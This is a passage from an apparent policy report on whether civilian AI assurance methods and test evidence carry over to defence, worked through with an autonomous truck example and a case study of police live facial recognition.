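Even where the team expects evidence to still apply, a short test is worthwhile. Suppose the truck misreads 1 per cent of daylight scenes in the quarry, and the team expects the same on an Army training area. The team could test the truck on 300 independent daylight scenes there and re-examine the old evidence if it misreads eight or more. If the error rate is still 1 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 per cent. If the unfamiliar ground has raised the rate to 5 per cent, the test will detect the increase about 98 per cent of the time.

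### How a change of conditions changes the score

Suppose the truck's perception is right in 99 per cent of scenes by day, 90 per cent at night and 60 per cent in smoke. The quarry works 90 per cent by day and 10 per cent at night, so the truck's average accuracy there is:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.1%

The Army expects to use it 40 per cent of the time by day, 40 per cent at night and 20 per cent in smoke:

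0.4 × 99% + 0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 87.6%

The truck and its software are the same, but the error rate has risen from 1.9 to 12.4 per cent, more than six times as high. A breakdown by condition shows where the errors come from:

| Condition | Errors per 1,000 scenes in the quarry | Errors per 1,000 scenes in military use |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 9 | 4 |
| Night | 10 | 40 |
| Smoke | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 19 | 124 |

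Scenes with smoke make up a fifth of military use but account for nearly two-thirds of the errors. More work on daylight performance would help very little, since removing every daylight error would raise the military average by only 0.4 percentage points. Halving the errors in smoke would raise it by 4 points. The team could also have the truck stop whenever it meets smoke. The system would then be right in 94.5 per cent of the remaining scenes, but stopping near the front is also dangerous.

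The team could have set limits on the military average before testing in smoke. Day and night together contribute 75.6 percentage points and smoke can add between 0 and 20, so the average had to lie between 75.6 and 95.6 per cent. Even a perfect score in smoke would have left the truck below its quarry score. If the team then tests 200 independent smoke scenes and the truck gets 120 right, the plausible range narrows to between about 86 and 89 per cent, assuming the day and night figures are exact.

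This calculation requires knowing how often each condition occurs. Darkness is easy to predict, because the length of a January night in Estonia is known. Smoke is harder, because an enemy who learns that it blinds the truck will use more of it. If the enemy covers the route with smoke half the time, and the rest is split equally between day and night, the average falls to about 77 per cent. If the enemy uses smoke every time, it falls to 60 per cent. Past records cannot show how often smoke will occur, because that depends on what the enemy knows and wants, and both can change after one successful ambush.

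The truck could do even worse than 60 per cent. The enemy might use smoke at night, which the team has not tested, or something not on the list, such as a sheet painted to look like an empty road. The team should therefore report each condition separately and estimate how hard it would be for an enemy to create. Smoke takes equipment, drifts with the wind and hides the truck from the enemy's own gunners. A painted sheet costs very little. If it fools the truck, the engineers need to fix the weakness, even though such a sheet would never appear in a quarry.

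### Attempts so far

Defence has already borrowed the idea of an operational design domain, which engineers developed for self-driving cars and JSP 936 now applies to defence AI. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, from WMG at the University of Warwick, describes how the idea spread through civilian transport. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 1883 for road vehicles in 2020 and built on it to produce BSI Flex 1904, a similar vocabulary for drones and other new kinds of aircraft, first published in 2024.

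Maritime engineers adopted the idea too, but found they also needed an "operational envelope", which covers both the surroundings and how people and the system share control. The MOD could use something similar for a warship's missile defences, because the conditions in which they are safe differ between manual and automatic modes. Road engineers, in turn, are using aviation's experience of safety management, and of deciding when to trust a simulator, to prepare regulations for self-driving vehicles.

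In these cases the sectors shared methods and the beginnings of standards, but not test results. A drone maker still has to test its drone, even if cars have a good safety record. WMG claims "widespread adoption" of the cross-sector approach, but it is an advocate that helped to launch the approach. Even widespread adoption would not show that the approach prevents accidents.

Model cards, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019, are another civilian method now in government use. Karner and colleagues cite GCHQ's Bailo and the public model-sharing site Hugging Face as sources on the practice. They also cite *Assuring AI-enabled uncrewed systems: identifying promising practice for defence*, a September 2025 Alan Turing Institute report by Anna Knack and colleagues. Knack worked on both studies, and the later one builds on the earlier. Interviewees in the later study still called AI assurance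 in defence "nascent", so good practice had evidently not spread far by late 2025.

Safety arguments draw on both defence and civilian practice. The sources for *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) include Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056, a British specification for trials of automated road vehicles, a study of machine learning for detecting pedestrians at crossings, and an American standard for keeping drones within safe limits of flight. In the American defence framework described earlier, Kapusta and colleagues organise evidence around explicit claims, as many civilian safety engineers do. Their process has three phases, in which a team prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it while the system is in service.

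*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Manchester in September 2024 where six civilian regulatory and assurance bodies compared their requirements. The bodies were responsible for workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. The evidence they wanted for inspection robots included systematic hazard analysis, simulated and physical tests, proof that operators could intervene, and tests showing that a robot's safety system was independent of its AI. A military assessor could ask for all of this, but no defence regulator took part, so the workshop could not show whether one would accept the same evidence.

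One of the workshop's examples shows how engineers can reuse an assurance method but not its result. A commercial wheeled robot inspects a room that contains radioactive material. Separate software monitors the robot and steps in if it breaks a safety rule, and engineers prove mathematically that this software behaves as intended. The assumptions for the mission are that the robot has a detailed map of inspection points, that its charging station is outside the room and that radiation levels stay stable. An Army bomb-disposal team could use the same design and the same kind of proof for a robot that searches damaged buildings. But a collapsing wall could make the map wrong, so the engineers would have to replace that assumption and check whether the proof still worked. The regulators identified this kind of problem themselves, and Abeywickrama and colleagues list the use of robots for tasks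 beyond their original safety limits among the main difficulties.

In August 2026, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, set out a more ambitious plan in *Software-Defined Defence*. They regard the relevance of civilian technology as settled and ask what engineers must add, test or harden before it can be trusted against an enemy. They propose adversarial tests and trials of jam-resistant communications in 2026–27, followed by step-by-step certification and an open benchmark for robustness by 2029, and validation under real operational conditions in 2029–30. Many of the methods have a strong record in car-making, energy and other industries, but on this timetable the most important military evidence is still several years away. The institute has an interest in the plan going ahead because it offers its own tools and staff for the work.

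A team has to know what kind of system it is assuring before it can apply a civilian standard. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reported in September that the MOD and the Defence Maritime Regulator were still working out how to regulate and classify these vessels. An uncrewed boat that surveys the seabed has close civilian equivalents, but a similar boat packed with explosives is more like a missile, and rules for workboats would cover only part of the danger.

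Definitions also vary. According to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026), the MOD's February review of regulation defines autonomous systems as those that can "sense, decide, and act" with some independence. JSP 936 uses a narrower definition, in which a system works towards a high-level goal without depending on human oversight. A truck that brakes by itself but otherwise follows a driver's commands might meet the first definition but not the second, and its supplier would then have to ask which rules applied.

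None of these attempts shows whether evidence from civilian use can predict military performance. The MOD could find out by recording its predictions and comparing them with test results. In the truck example, the team would write down 87.6 per cent before a realistic exercise with the expected mix of conditions. A score of 87 per cent would suggest that the team had identified the important differences, while 70 per cent would show that it had missed something. After 20 such projects, the MOD could publish the typical gap between prediction and result without naming a system or revealing its weaknesses. It appears not to have published any such comparison.

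### The case for borrowing

Civilian and military systems often share technology. A military headquarters and an insurance company may use the same language model, so a fault that the insurer finds could also affect the headquarters. But many failures arise when engineers combine components. Karner and colleagues warn that public testing laboratories may miss these integration risks if they concentrate on individual commercial models rather than defence uses. The MOD therefore has good reason to reuse civilian methods, standards and results for shared components, but it still has to test the complete system.

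Civilian users also have far more operating experience. Suppose quarry trucks have driven 10 million km without a failure of the brake computer, and Army prototypes have driven 20,000 km. By the rule of three, the quarry record supports a claim of fewer than 0.3 failures per million km, and the Army record a claim of fewer than 150. The Army could not match the quarry record at a reasonable cost. But even a large record is no evidence about conditions it doesn't include. The quarry trucks never drove through smoke, so their record does not show how well the truck sees in it. The civilian record is most useful for parts of the system that work the same way in both settings.

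Specialists are scarce, and CSIS points out that much of Britain's AI talent works in firms that grew up around civilian markets. In a 2025 report, Parliament's Defence Committee urged the government to make it easier for specialists to move between civilian and defence work. Common methods and standards would help, because an engineer from a car company could start work without learning a new vocabulary. But this familiarity could also hide gaps in their knowledge, such as how an exhausted crew uses a truck under fire. Karner and colleagues list knowledge of the defence sector among the skills an assurer needs. Newcomers could acquire some of it by working alongside soldiers.

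Reusing civilian test evidence can save a great deal of money. The full set of bus tests in the section on testing needed 7,176 trials, spread over 24 combinations of conditions. If civilian evidence were good enough for 16 of these, the MOD would need only 2,392 trials for the other eight. At £200 a trial, it would save about £957,000. The MOD would spend some of this on studying the supplier's records and checking that the evidence applied, and a supplier that knew the value of its data might charge for it. The saving is real only if the MOD can inspect the results, because a summary on a sales sheet is not enough to justify skipping a trial.

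Public standards are also open to criticism from researchers, regulators and rival companies, whereas few people outside defence have seen Part 2 of JSP 936. One objection is that companies with products to sell help to write many standards and may keep the requirements easy, but openness at least allows others to notice this. Openness improves the standard, but an outsider who has read the standard still cannot tell whether a secret project has followed it.

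### The case against

The most serious obstacle to reusing civilian test results in defence is the presence of an enemy. Civilian developers usually estimate how often a condition will occur, and an enemy can make those estimates worthless. However, many civilian systems have enemies too. Banks face fraudsters, and Sofia and colleagues compare an energy network under sustained cyber attack to a military command system. Methods from these fields may suit defence better than methods from quarrying. Standards that consider only accidents need an added requirement for attacks, and systems tested in peaceful conditions need new adversarial tests.

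Combat data is scarce, and commanders cannot repeat a battle 299 times to get a clean sample. A civilian standard that demands large amounts of representative data may therefore be impossible to meet for some military uses. But the shortage makes a disciplined method more valuable, because the team has to decide which few trials would be most informative. It does not justify treating civilian results as if they came from combat. Data from Ukraine and simulation can fill some of the gaps, and where they cannot, the team can restrict how the system is used.

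Some civilian safety methods could apply to weapons, even though weapons are meant to cause harm and most civilian safety standards treat any injury as a failure. JSP 936 separates a weapon's intended effect from other harm, and civilian engineers make a similar distinction for radiotherapy machines, which kill cancer cells on purpose but must spare healthy tissue. The methods for analysing a beam that misses its target could also help analyse a missile that misses. However, no standard for medical equipment covers whether a target is lawful or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so the MOD still needs military rules and legal advice on those questions.

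The two sectors may also accept different levels of risk. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles on British roads to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An army might accept a less safe self-driving truck if the alternative were sending two soldiers through shellfire. Karner and colleagues found that police organisations were relatively cautious about AI, while the need for an advantage in war influenced defence's appetite for risk. This is a good argument against copying a civilian pass mark, but not against using civilian methods of measurement, because a system's error rate is the same whether or not a commander accepts it.

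Armed forces can use civilian procedures for urgent updates if they avoid slow standards and prepare quick methods in advance. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox", in which armed forces buy equipment over decades but need to update its software within days or hours. BSI took four years to get from its road vocabulary to the first version for aircraft, and an army at war cannot wait that long. But it can use an existing standard at once, which is much faster than writing a military one. A team that agrees its methods and prepares its test sites in peacetime can check an urgent update in a day. If even that takes too long, a commander can limit the new version to a few vehicles and tasks.

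Secrecy makes it harder for civilian experts to check how the MOD has used their work, although it does not make their results less valid. Experts who publish a method may never learn that it failed in a military trial. The MOD's own cleared staff can apply public methods and standards in secret, but the MOD then loses much of the outside scrutiny that made those methods attractive.

### What civilian sectors could learn from defence

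Karner and colleagues draw lessons from defence, policing and national security for the rest of the economy. They recommend, among other things, that each sector set out its own requirements, that the government train the people who buy AI, and that a certification scheme help customers find good assurers. These ideas are sensible, but they come from the sector's problems as much as its successes, since defence itself has too few trained buyers and certified assurers.

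Defence has more to teach about adversarial testing. An electricity company might check a model that forecasts demand by running it on last year's figures. A red team would also send false meter readings to see whether it could trick the company into generating too little power. Civilian cyber security teams already test networks this way, so they would need to extend the tests to the model and its data. A small charity that uses AI to sort emails would gain much less, because few people have a reason to attack it.

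Civilian organisations could also copy military trials. Suppose a hospital buys software to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The hospital could test it in a rehearsal at the end of a night shift, with the records system switched off and some wrong recommendations planted among the right ones. Hospitals already rehearse for major accidents, so the extra cost might be modest. The organisers would have to count the errors, as in a military exercise.

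A third lesson is to have one named person accept the risk, as military aviation does with its duty holders. A council that uses AI to flag families for social worker visits could name an official who accepts the risk, sees the test results and can switch the system off. NHS organisations already apply this idea by appointing clinical safety officers for health software. Defence has not fully worked out how to apply it to AI. One official told Karner and colleagues that the forces have a process for taking huge risks on the battlefield, but added, "I don't know how we apply that to models."

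### Facial recognition: a case in between

Police use of live facial recognition shares features with both defence and civilian uses of AI. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and alerts an officer if it finds a likely match. As in defence, some of the people on the watchlist will try to evade it. But the police use it on British streets, and members of the public can challenge them in court.

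In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable, but held that the force still had to check for bias under the public sector equality duty. JSP 936 lists the MOD's policy on the same duty, JSP 887, among its related policies.

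The police later commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which published its findings in March 2023. At a match threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist who passed the camera. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly flagged black people more often than others.

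The results therefore apply only to particular settings. If 60,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past the camera during a football match, a force with a list of 1,000 would expect about one false alert, and one with a list of 10,000 would expect about ten. A force that lowered the threshold to catch more suspects could no longer rely on the finding about bias. To reuse the laboratory's results, a force needs to compare its own threshold, watchlist, cameras and lighting with those in the tests, much as the Army team compared the quarry with the front.

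The MOD could learn from how much detail the police were able to publish. Suspects can read the report, but its overall error rates do not show them how to avoid recognition. The MOD may be less able to publish this much about a weapon, but it could do so for many administrative tools. Despite independent testing, Karner and colleagues found that police forces still differed in how they assured AI and how much risk they would accept. Some plan to set up a national centre for AI in policing, with a testing laboratory.

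That laboratory could in turn borrow from defence. Error rates for people walking past normally do not show how often a wanted person with a mask, a hat or heavy make-up would escape notice. Military testers have experience of people who deliberately hide from sensors. techUK, whose members would benefit from a larger market for assurance, wants formal arrangements for sharing lessons between sectors and for joint pilot projects. The police and Dstl could run such a pilot on attempts to evade recognition, publishing the test method for shops, airports and other users but keeping the list of successful disguises to themselves.
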